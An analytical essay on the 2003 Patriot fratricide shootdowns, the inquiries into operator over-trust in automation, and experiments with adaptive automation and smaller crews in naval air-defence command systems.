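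Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the engines started and found it working. The navigator checked the switches at the proper times during the flight. But the investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF challenge during the mission. They thought the power supply had most likely failed, and that some failures of this kind might not show in the cockpit. Procedures existed for returning without IFF, but the crew did not know they needed them.

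The Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. It was operating on its own because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so its crew had poor information about the friendly aircraft around them.

As the Tornado began its descent towards the base, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The IFF challenge brought no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly.

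According to the RAF summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they approved the engagement rather than failed to stop one. This fits what Kahn and colleagues write about some of the 2003 incidents, in which Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification.

The crew apparently had no independent evidence to check the label against. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the computer's criteria for identifying a missile. An operator who saw "missile" and "no reply" could easily have taken them as two separate pieces of evidence, although the first was partly based on the second. The battalion might have known that two Tornados were due back, but the crew could not easily ask.

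The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The investigators counted this as a contributory factor, but the codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in that form, and a power failure might have disabled its whole IFF device.

The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a short delay gives an 80 per cent chance of saving two airmen if the track is friendly, but adds 20 percentage points to the chance that four soldiers die if it is a missile. Waiting then leads to fewer deaths on average unless the chance of a real missile is above two-thirds. The right choice therefore depends heavily on how likely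 an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was that night. But the crew had trained on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The computer's criteria were also generic, covering the many types of anti-radiation missile in use around the world.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still initiate an engagement, but no missile would launch until someone made a launcher ready.

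On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference from radars caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending them to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired at the false track. The tactical director either did not know about the setting or forgot it under pressure.

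The missile was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight. Hawley thinks the seeker searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing and locked on to White's aircraft, which happened to be there. He doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

US Central Command gave a different account, finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). The published summary gave no reason for the mistake. It also stated that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but did not elaborate (NBC News, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*).

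The two accounts may be compatible. According to *Machine Failing*, neighbouring Patriot radars could create false tracks when they followed the same aircraft. If the radars were following White's jet, their interference could have created the track that the operators took for a missile. In that case, the agreement between two batteries and a command centre was weak evidence that the missile was real, because the same interference could have misled all three. Ten months before Central Command released its findings, Riggs (2004) asked in the television investigation *Blue On Blue* whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded system had contributed.

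The standby arrangement was dangerous because the order to make a launcher ready has different effects in the two modes. In semi-automatic mode it only prepares the launcher, and someone still has to approve the launch, while in automatic mode it removes the last obstacle to firing. The safeguard the commanders had added therefore worked only if everyone remembered how a switch in another vehicle was set.

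### The Army Research Laboratory's inquiry

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert. In his email, he described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the inquiry, describes its methods in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). His team spent most of the summer and autumn reading documents about the shootdowns, interviewing people who knew the system, and observing Patriot training and operations. The team reported to Vane in October.

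The report had two main findings. First, Patriot's designers had automated every function they could and left operators to monitor and override the system, without thinking enough about whether people could do this. The team called this "undisciplined automation". Second, crews had relied on the system too much, which the team called "automation misuse". The team avoided putting too much blame on the crews, who had done what their training and commanders encouraged. It traced their failures to earlier decisions by designers, testers, trainers and commanders.

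The team recommended giving operators effective control over decisions to fire and reconsidering how much expertise they needed. It used "expertise" to mean the ability to think critically about an unfamiliar situation, as opposed to performing a drill.

These findings are plausible, but the inquiry was not an experiment and did not compare crews with more and less automation. Hawley's accounts of the team's work give no measurements of vigilance or trust. Before the inquiry began, Vane had told the team that he was worried about poor vigilance and "unwarranted trust in automation", so the team may have found these problems because it had been asked to look for them. Hawley also already had a view, having warned the Army in 1992 against relying on automatic mode and published *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994).

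One of the Army's investigators told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the 2003 war. A warning given 11 years before an accident is more impressive than an explanation given afterwards, but outsiders can't easily check this one because the paper was not published until 2005, when a version appeared as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco).

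Other inquiries support the finding on trust. The RAF's investigators wrote that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that operators were trained to trust the software. It may therefore be wrong to call the crews' behaviour a bias, since soldiers who follow a machine because the Army told them to are following instructions. Nobody can tell from the shootdowns whether they would have checked more carefully with different training.

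Poor vigilance explains the shootdowns less well, and Vane's "one minute of panic" describes them better than his 24 hours of boredom. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw the track, noted the missing reply and acted within a minute. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case also reacted promptly to what he saw. In both cases people noticed the alert but did not know what had caused it or what their own action would do.

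### What the official investigations blamed

Central Command reached the narrowest conclusion about the Tornado. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure of the aircraft's IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The RAF also found an IFF fault, but listed it as one of eight contributory factors, which included Patriot's missile criteria, its rules of engagement, its crew's training and the routes planners had chosen for returning aircraft.

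Hawley reports that the Army's own board of inquiry criticised rote drills and a "blind faith in technology". The board also recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome overestimate how clear the evidence was beforehand.

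The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls: encrypted IFF that worked very poorly, weak links between air defence systems, and a Patriot operating method better suited to heavy missile attacks than to this war. Exercises had already exposed the IFF problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. *Machine Failing* adds that operational tests had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army had neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it.

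Not all the remedies that follow from these findings would have helped in both cases. The table gives a rough judgement, assuming Hawley is right about the false track.

| Remedy | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Working IFF on the aircraft | Would have prevented the shootdown, according to the RAF | Probably no help, since the system was engaging a false track and not the jet |
| Full communications with the battalion | Would probably have helped | Uncertain; the fatal order came from the battalion |
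| Missile criteria matched to the Iraqi threat | Would probably have helped | Uncertain; the false track looked like a ballistic missile |
| A separate step to approve each launch | Little help; the crew apparently gave approval | Would probably have gained time for a second look |
| Training on false alarms and false tracks | Might have helped | Might have helped |

Training might have helped in both cases, but *Machine Failing* suggests that even experienced operators probably could not have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. The RAF's finding about waiting partly addresses this, since an operator who knew that an aircraft starting its descent could look like an anti-radiation missile would have had a reason to watch the track for a few more seconds.

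### What the Army changed

The most direct change was a control called Weapon Safe, which replaced putting launchers on standby. When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement, and making a launcher ready no longer fires a missile. This fixes the ambiguity that contributed to White's death. It would have done little for the Tornado crew, because the operators who shot them down had the wrong label in front of them and apparently consented to the launch.

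The Army also added more oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. Instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach operators how to question the computer's classification. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong.

Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school also tried training soldiers from an operational unit through deliberate practice, in which expert instructors give trainees difficult cases and feedback on specific weaknesses. Hawley reports positive results but gives no scores. The Army then let units acquire the extra training equipment, but it largely ignored the new way of teaching, which his team thought more important.

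In 2011 the Pentagon's director of operational testing still reported that Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training had not become substantially longer and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He doesn't say how many occurred, so it is unclear whether they had become rarer.

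### Why it is hard to take over from automation

Automation usually lowers routine workload because the machine does the searching, sorting and calculating, but it can also make it harder for operators to intervene suddenly. Onnasch and colleagues found that this difficulty was most likely once a machine selects actions, as Patriot does in both its modes.

Long periods of monitoring are part of the difficulty. The Defense Science Board counted up to 40 American Patriot units in the 30 days of fighting, which made 11 engagements. If all 40 were on duty throughout, that is one engagement for every 109 days a unit spent on watch, or one in about 218 twelve-hour shifts. Hawley points out that the operator must still watch continuously for signs that something is wrong, and that an automated system often has more components to watch than the one it replaced.

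Rare engagements also make it hard to learn how far to trust the machine. If a system has classified nine targets correctly in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as 28 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Few crews saw even one engagement in 2003. Hawley wants operators to build trust gradually through experience, but combat will seldom provide enough. They would have to get that experience in simulators, from scenarios in which the computer is sometimes wrong.

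Operators also lose practice when a computer identifies tracks for them. Identifying tracks by hand every day teaches them how aircraft normally approach a base and which radars tend to produce false returns. They have less reason to learn this when they watch a computer do the work, and they may forget it. Hawley estimates that a Patriot operator needs several years of full-time work to become competent, but the Army's personnel system often moves people on sooner.

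Kahn and colleagues give the example of an Air France airliner whose autopilot shut off over the Atlantic in 2009 because of ice. The pilots then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall. Automation had made stalls rare, and later commentators blamed a loss of flying skill. But the pilots also received a confusing series of warnings, and the accident does not show how much each factor contributed.

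The operator who takes over may also lack context. An officer who has worked on a track from the start knows where it came from, whom the crew has asked about it and what doubts remain. A supervisor who first looks at it when the alarm sounds has to work all this out. If that takes 30 seconds, the Tornado crew would have used half their time, and an operator with 15 seconds to reject a launch could not finish. The supervisor can then either trust the computer or stop the launch without knowing whether the threat is real.

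Automation was only partly responsible for the missing context in 2003. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked communications equipment, and a crew with an older, manual system would have been just as isolated. The Defense Science Board remarked that a Patriot battery can be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

There is little experimental evidence on Patriot crews. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, in a paper on training for supervisory control, write that research has largely neglected the subject in air and missile defence, and that most of the relevant work concerns equipment design. In the submarine experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students coped fairly well after an aid began to fail, which is a reason not to assume that supervisors always lose the ability to take over. But those students had used the aid only briefly, so they had little skill to lose and had not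 been through months of boredom.

### Hawley's later judgements

Hawley became more pessimistic after the inquiry. In 2017 he wrote that people are very poor at supervisory control, and that expecting them to do it reliably with a complex system is in many respects unreasonable. He was no longer sure what adequate training for the job would involve. He also argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules require.

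These judgements go further than the evidence from 2003. Two shootdowns can show that particular crews failed to correct a machine, but not how often a well-trained crew would succeed. Estimating that would also require cases in which operators stopped a wrong engagement, which investigators examine less often. Hawley's view is valuable because he draws on research in other fields and decades of watching Patriot crews, but his conclusion that the task is close to impossible for people is an expert's opinion.

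He also sees that present automation is not reliable enough to work alone and that people are not good enough at supervising it. He calls this the "dangerous middle ground" and expects such accidents to remain possible. *Machine Failing* puts more of the responsibility on how the Army bought the software. Operators tested Patriot only after its design was nearly complete, when basic changes were slow and expensive. The two explanations are compatible, and earlier tests with soldiers might have shown that the supervisor's job was too hard.

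### When there is no time for a human decision

Despite his doubts, Hawley supports automatic engagement in a mass attack by ballistic missiles. If 24 missiles each take about a minute to cross their last 100 kilometres, and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each engagement, the operator can approve six before the first missiles land. An operator who insists on understanding every track could therefore lose the city the battery is defending. Hawley warns against both this excessive control and blind trust.

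Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 partly supports him. The Defense Science Board reports that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles did damage.

After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, restored human control by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific engagement. Hawley notes that there is often no time to request approval before a ballistic missile arrives. In his view, the decision took Patriot out of the war, and it was lucky that no more missiles came.

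The objection to automatic engagement is that nobody corrects the system's classification errors. Even if these errors are very rare per sortie, they can make up a large share of engagements when there are few real missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days, and Patriot units shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. Those two shootdowns were 18 per cent of the American units' 11 engagements. In a raid of several hundred missiles with few friendly aircraft in the air, the same error rate would account for a tiny share of engagements.

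A veto helps little in a mass raid. If 24 tracks appear together and the operator has 15 seconds, an operator who needs five seconds per track can check only three. The system would engage the other 21 without a human check, although a person was formally supervising it.

Human supervision does not guard against a failure to fire either. In 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. *Machine Failing* explains that a timing error in the software made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran without a restart. Engineers knew about the fault and had written a correction, but had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. The screen showed no decision to the operator watching it, so there was nothing to override.

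Some designers would have people exercise control earlier. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) consider defence against hypersonic weapons, which leave even less time to respond. They ask whether users should control only the planning of what the automation will do, instead of starting and stopping it, but concede that the question has no clear answer yet. Aegis doctrines already rely partly on such planning, and the RAF's proposal to match Patriot's criteria to the weapons Iraq actually had follows the same principle.

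Control of this kind works only as well as the categories that people choose in advance. Ballistic missiles are a relatively good category for automatic engagement because no aircraft flies such a path, although the false track of 2 April shows that the radar can produce a track for a missile that doesn't exist. Anti-radiation missiles are a much worse category because a jet descending towards its base can look similar. During the invasion, American Patriot units fired at one supposed anti-radiation missile that was actually the Tornado.

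## Shifting tasks between crew and machine as workload changes

When a Patriot crew selects automatic mode, the setting covers a whole class of targets until someone changes it. A setting that is right during a raid may be dangerous an hour later. Adaptive automation instead takes over tasks when demand on the operator is high and returns them when demand falls.

Returning tasks to an officer matters because one with too little to do also loses track of events. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski say the aim is to keep workload within a suitable band. They compare this to an aircraft's fuel controller, which adjusts as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. However, an officer's workload is much harder to measure than an aircraft's weight.

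### Dividing authority over each track

De Greef and Arciszewski developed their approach at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, for the software that a warship's crew uses to follow contacts and direct weapons. In their design, the officer and the computer each identify every track, and the system stores both answers, so the computer can take over a track at once. Four levels of authority determine how the system uses the computer's answer.

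| Level | Use of the computer's answer |
|---|---|
| ADVICE | The officer can look it up |
| CONSENT | The system alerts the officer when the two answers differ |
| VETO | The system acts on it and alerts the officer, who can intervene |
| SYSTEM | The system acts on it without alerting the officer |

The level of automation can differ between tracks and between tasks. For example, the computer could identify airliners at the VETO level while the officer identifies everything else and makes every decision to fire.

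The officer also limits how far the system can shift tasks between crew and machine. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) describes "working agreements", in which the user sets the lowest and highest levels of automation in advance. Like Aegis doctrines, these agreements can go out of date.

Within these limits, the system can provide global or local aiding. Global aiding relieves an overloaded officer by taking over the tracks that matter least to their understanding of the situation. Local aiding is a backup for a single track, such as a missile that nobody has engaged by a certain distance. An officer who isn't overloaded may still need local aiding, because people also miss things when they are distracted or keep putting off a difficult decision.

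### Signs that the operator needs help

A critical range is a simple trigger for local aiding because the system only has to measure a distance. Global aiding is harder to trigger, since the system has to estimate how the officer is coping.

One approach is to estimate the demand on an operator from the tracks themselves. The Dutch researchers used a model by Mark Neerincx with three factors: the share of time a person is busy, how often they switch between tasks, and how much thought each task requires. With more tracks, the operator is busy for more of the time and switches tasks more often. Unknown, suspect and hostile tracks require more thought than friendly or neutral ones.

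Eighteen students tested this on a simplified naval console. The easiest scenario had 9 tracks, 1 of which behaved in a hostile way. The middle one had 19 tracks, 7 of them hostile, and the hardest had 34, 16 of them hostile. The students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and the average ratings differed significantly between all three scenarios. But the total number of tracks and the number of hostile ones rose together, so the results don't show how much weight a trigger should give to each.

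Another approach is to watch for late actions. *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (de Greef and Arciszewski, 2007) bases the trigger for help on how long an officer takes to acknowledge new information about a track. One Dutch warfare officer averaged 32.9 seconds over three scenarios. The researchers added the standard error, 3 seconds, to set the threshold at 35.9 seconds. In one scenario, 7 of the officer's 21 responses were slower than that.

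This threshold is too sensitive. A standard error measures how precisely the average is known, not how much individual responses normally vary, and it shrinks as the system collects more data. If all three scenarios had 21 signals, the standard deviation of the responses was about 24 seconds (3 × √63), so many normal responses would exceed the threshold. The signals in the log were also unevenly spaced, with none for more than seven minutes in the middle of the scenario and five within seven seconds at the end. The researchers concluded that the trigger also needed other information.

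They later added a count of the tracks on which the officer and the computer disagree. A rising count suggests that the officer has not caught up with new data, but it could also mean that the computer is wrong. If an IFF fault like the Gettysburg's made the computer label friendly jets as suspect, an officer who correctly called them friendly would raise the count. The system could then classify the officer as overloaded and give the computer more authority when its answers were least reliable. A working agreement could prevent this only if the officer had excluded such tracks beforehand.

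Physical signs of workload can be measured even when the computer is wrong about the tracks. De Greef, Lafeber and colleagues (2009), in *Eye Movement as Indicators of Mental Workload to Trigger Adaptive Automation*, tracked the students' eyes during the three scenarios and obtained usable data from 13 of them. Their eyes rested on a track for an average of 249 milliseconds in the easiest scenario, 288 under normal load and 335 under overload, and all three differences were significant. Pupils were wider in the two busier scenarios than in the easiest, but did not differ significantly between normal load and overload, which is the difference a trigger most needs to detect. Changes in lighting or screen brightness also affect pupil size.

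Even the better of these measures would need calibrating for each officer. The standard deviation between students was more than 100 milliseconds in every scenario, while the averages for neighbouring scenarios differed by less than 50 milliseconds. A reading of 300 milliseconds could therefore come from a relaxed student or an overloaded one. The body also takes time to react to workload. In *The role of operator state assessment in adaptive automation*, Veltman and Jansen (2006) found that their physiological measures gave a good general picture of workload but could not yet estimate it well while a person was working.

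### A surge of tracks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer needs two seconds a minute to keep up with an ordinary track and eight for an ambiguous one. Ten ordinary and two ambiguous tracks take 36 seconds of every minute, or 60 per cent of the officer's time. If eight more tracks appear, three of them ambiguous, the work rises to 70 seconds a minute, ten more than the officer has.

The system is set to shift work when the officer is busy more than 80 per cent of the time, the top of the range usually considered acceptable. The working agreement lets the computer identify ordinary tracks at the VETO level but not ambiguous ones, so it takes over the 15 ordinary tracks. Each minute, the officer still spends 7.5 seconds on alerts about these tracks, half a second for each, and 40 seconds on the five ambiguous tracks, which brings the officer's load down to 79 per cent.

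While the officer is studying one ambiguous aircraft, another that is still unidentified comes within 25 nautical miles of the ship. At 500 knots, it is three minutes away. This triggers local aiding even though the officer's total load is now acceptable. Under the agreement, the computer may not identify this aircraft, so the system only alerts the officer and shows the computer's assessment.

Ten minutes later, the three new ambiguous aircraft have turned out to be airliners, and the computer has taken them over as well. The officer spends 16 seconds a minute on the two remaining ambiguous tracks and nine on alerts, and is busy 42 per cent of the time. That leaves time for more tracks, but returning all 18 of the others would raise the load to 87 per cent, and the system would immediately take them back.

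To avoid this, the system has to calculate what the load will be after it returns tracks. With a limit of 60 per cent, it can return seven of the 18. The calculation is harder with real officers because they also change how they work when demand rises. Veltman and Jansen warn that a system that adapts to a person who is already adapting is likely to become unstable.

### The Dutch experiment with naval officers

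Four Dutch warfare officers and four assistants tested an adaptive system against a non-adaptive version. After a day of instruction and practice, they each worked alone at a simulated ship's workstation with four touch screens. They had to identify contacts, defend the ship, steer it and direct a helicopter. The four scenarios lasted about 20 minutes each. Two involved conventional warfare, and two involved smugglers and a possible terrorist attack. The system shifted tasks mainly in response to the participants' performance.

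De Greef and Arciszewski report that performance clearly improved with the adaptive version, while ratings of workload and trust did not differ between the two versions. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010), apparently about the same experiment, reports an efficiency gain of 60 per cent overall and 65 per cent in the more complicated scenarios. Its abstract also reports no negative side effects. A gain in efficiency does not establish accuracy, because a computer that takes over identifications will shorten the officer's queue whether or not its identifications are right.

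The runs without adaptation may explain why workload ratings didn't change. The smuggling scenarios had more ambiguous tracks than the conventional ones, and participants responded more slowly and left more tracks waiting, but they rated their workload about the same. De Greef and Arciszewski think participants kept their effort at a comfortable level by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of missing something farther out. One participant said his rating should have been five, the maximum, for much of the time because he had not finished all the work.

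The adaptive system may therefore have helped even though workload ratings didn't change. Participants may have used the time it saved to look at tracks they would otherwise have neglected. The unchanged ratings also mean that a system that relied on them would have missed much of the overload.

The warfare officers also left more signals unanswered than the assistants, especially in the smuggling scenarios. Assistants train to build a complete picture, while warfare officers train to deal with the difficult cases and normally leave the easy ones to an assistant. A trigger that counts unanswered signals could therefore activate when an officer has chosen to leave easy cases and is not overloaded. It might still be right for the machine to take over the easy tracks, but taking over the difficult ones would interfere with the officer's chosen work.

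The experiment had only eight participants, so it provides a rough estimate at best. It also compared a system that could take over work with one that could not, so it doesn't show whether the timing of the help mattered. A system that always identified the same easy tracks might have done as well. To test the timing, the researchers would have needed a third condition with the same amount of automation at times unrelated to the officers' load. They also designed all the scenarios to be demanding, which made the experiment a poor test of how well officers take tasks back when demand falls.

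### The Multi-Modal Watchstation and smaller crews

The US Navy wanted automation to reduce the size of crews as well as help them. It planned to cut the crew of its new DD 21 class of ships from 350 to 95. Osga (2003), in *Human-Centered Shipboard Systems and Operations*, describes a console built for this purpose, the Multi-Modal Watchstation, which had several displays and accepted touch, keyboard, mouse and speech. The Dutch system depended on detecting overload, but the Watchstation identified tracks automatically at all times. A later version also managed the operator's list of tasks.

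This task manager applied the rules of engagement to each track. When an aircraft met the conditions for a query, an icon appeared in a list. The operator could select it to see the aircraft's data and a prepared message, then send the message by synthesised voice over the radio while working on something else. The icon remained until the operator selected it or the track disappeared, so the operator did not have to remember which queries and warnings were still due. Relying on memory for this had been a common source of error in the Navy's earlier baseline experiment.

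*Verifying and Validating the Aegis Air Defense Warfare Human Performance Model*, by Brockett, Scott-Nash and Pharmer, describes a test of the new console with smaller teams. Eight teams of eight people worked through a two-hour air defence scenario on their usual equipment, aboard ships tied up at a pier. Teams of four then ran the same scenario on the new consoles after two hours of training. The scenario contained more than 80 air tracks, and the second hour was harder than the first. Elsewhere, the paper gives the team sizes as nine and five.

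The smaller teams took 30 per cent less time on average to begin reporting a new track. Workload per person also fell, though by very different amounts depending on who judged it.

| Judge of workload | Change over both hours | First hour | Second hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team members (modified NASA-TLX) | −12% | −17.3% | −7.3% |
| Team leaders | −2% | −9.7% | +4.2% |
| Outside experts | −32% | −36.1% | −27.8% |

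All three sets of judgements show less benefit in the harder hour. Members' average workload ratings rose by 11 per cent between the two hours in the full teams and by 23 per cent in the small ones. If each had risen by the same number of points again, the small teams' advantage would have disappeared. The leaders judged that it had already gone. The small teams may therefore have had enough people for this scenario but little spare capacity for a harder one.

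The average also understates how much work the consoles saved. If four people each have 88 per cent of the workload that each of eight people had before, the team's total is 44 per cent of what it was. With teams of five and nine, it is 49 per cent. Workload ratings can't strictly be added like this, but the consoles seem to have removed about half the work. Most of that saving went into shrinking the team, and only a small part into making each person's job easier. A navy that kept all eight people could have used the saving for more careful checks or as a reserve for a large raid.

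Experts recorded how accurately the teams performed their tasks, but Brockett and colleagues don't report the scores. They describe the time operators on the new consoles spent verifying automatic identifications as negligible. Such quick checks save time but are unlikely to catch mistakes that require a second look at the evidence. The paper also doesn't state how many small teams took part. The smaller crews used different equipment, so the experiment can't separate the effect of team size from that of the consoles.

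Santoro and Kieras (2005), in *A Comparison of Air Defense Warfare Task Performance*, examined how the task manager affected performance. Tests with real crews had been inconclusive because experienced teams kept their usual chain of command and ways of communicating instead of following the new procedures. The researchers therefore built simulated operators that followed the procedures exactly. In scenarios with 70 tracks over about an hour and a half, these operators generally performed better with the task manager than without it.

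This result shows what the console could do for a crew that used it as intended. It can't show whether real crews would use it that way, and the tests with people suggest that they might not without more training or different roles. Osga similarly argues that decision aids can make smaller crews possible but do not reduce crew size unless the way the crew works also changes.

The Dutch and American experiments measured different things, so the results do not combine into one estimate of how much these systems help.

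| Comparison | Workload | Speed or efficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch participants with and without adaptive automation | Ratings did not differ | 60% gain in efficiency | No separate figure in the published summary |
| Small US teams with new consoles and full teams with old ones | 2% to 32% lower per person | New tracks reported in 30% less time | Recorded but not reported |
| Simulated US operators with and without the task manager | Not one of the main comparisons | Generally better | More a test of completing required tasks than of judging aircraft correctly |

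### The costs of switching

A system that waits for signs of overload offers help when the officer has the least time to understand it. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, reports three studies with 120 participants in which extra workload remained after switches between manual and automatic control. If an officer needs 20 seconds to work out what has changed, and shifting the task saves 10 seconds a minute, the officer saves no time overall for the first two minutes, during which an aircraft at 500 knots covers nearly 17 nautical miles.

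Designers can include the effort of switching in the decision to switch. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams*, by Giele, Mioch and colleagues, describes a model that does this for a person working with a search-and-rescue robot. The model weighs the person's workload against the effort of coordinating a new division of tasks. For air defence, such a model would tend to reallocate tasks during long surges rather than short ones, but it would have to predict how long each surge would last.

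De Greef and Arciszewski's 2007 proposal offers a partial solution. The system projects each track's course forward and counts how many will enter the officer's sector in the next few minutes. It could then shift work before the surge arrives, or keep tracks during a lull if another group is on its way. This would have worked well for bombers that a distant radar had already found, but it would not help with low-flying missiles that first appear close to the ship.

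Confusion over whether the officer or the computer is responsible for a track is harder to remedy. In the 2003 Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18, the tactical director apparently lost awareness of a single setting. An adaptive system that assigns identification, threat assessment and engagement separately for each of 20 tracks has 60 settings, and some change without the officer's involvement. If the system returns a track to an officer who believes the computer is still monitoring it, the track may go unmonitored.

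The Dutch design reduces this risk by alerting the officer at the VETO level, but the alerts take time to read. The SYSTEM level saves that time but gives the officer less information about what the computer has done. A colour or symbol on each track could show whether the officer or the computer is handling it, although a busy officer would still have to notice the change. Simple rules help more, such as letting the computer take over airliners but never unidentified aircraft. But these rules also limit how much work the system can remove, because ambiguous tracks take up most of the officer's time.

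### Switching by the machine or by the operator

Designers can let the operator, rather than the system, decide when to hand over tasks, an approach researchers call adaptable automation. This avoids surprise handovers, and the operator may know things the system doesn't, such as that a group of unknown aircraft is a returning strike force.

De Greef and Arciszewski object that an overloaded operator would probably neglect the extra job of shifting tasks to the machine. Operators may also fail to notice that they need help, as officers did in Feher and colleagues' bomber-raid experiments. A colleague could request help for them, but de Greef and Arciszewski expect that a supervisor would also need an independent measure of the operator's workload.

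No version of the Dutch naval experiment let officers control the switching. De Greef and Arciszewski list a 2006 experiment by Bailey and colleagues among the studies that favour adaptive automation. That experiment compared switching driven by brain signals with switching by hand, but it did not test naval officers, so it does not show what an experienced crew would do with the same choice.

Working agreements combine the two approaches, since officers set the limits beforehand and the system decides when to shift tasks within them. This seems the most promising arrangement for air defence because it doesn't require an overloaded officer to make an extra decision. Officers should still be able to take back a track at any time, because doing so could prevent a disaster if the system was wrong to take it and would do little harm otherwise.

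### Estimating workload in real time

In 2009 Arciszewski and colleagues found no examples in the literature of adaptive automation in real operational settings. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes a later field exercise in which one person supervised a swarm of robots through a virtual reality display, and an algorithm estimated several dimensions of that person's workload. Both swarm supervision and air defence involve watching many objects, but an air defence officer also has to judge the intentions of pilots who may not cooperate.

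US Air Force specialists were analysing battle managers' workload data from the July 2026 sprint, but the published accounts don't show whether any software used such data to adjust its help during a run. Neither the sprint nor the robot exercise tested a workload estimator on a fielded air defence system.

A workload estimator for a real watch would have to be more accurate than one for a short experiment. Suppose an officer is overloaded for 15 minutes of an eight-hour watch, and the system checks once a minute with 90 per cent accuracy. It would detect 13 or 14 of the overloaded minutes but would also report overload in about 47 of the other 465. More than three-quarters of its overload reports would be wrong. If the system waited for three reports in a row before shifting tasks, it would make far fewer unnecessary shifts, but an aircraft approaching at 500 knots would come 25 nautical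 miles closer during those three minutes.
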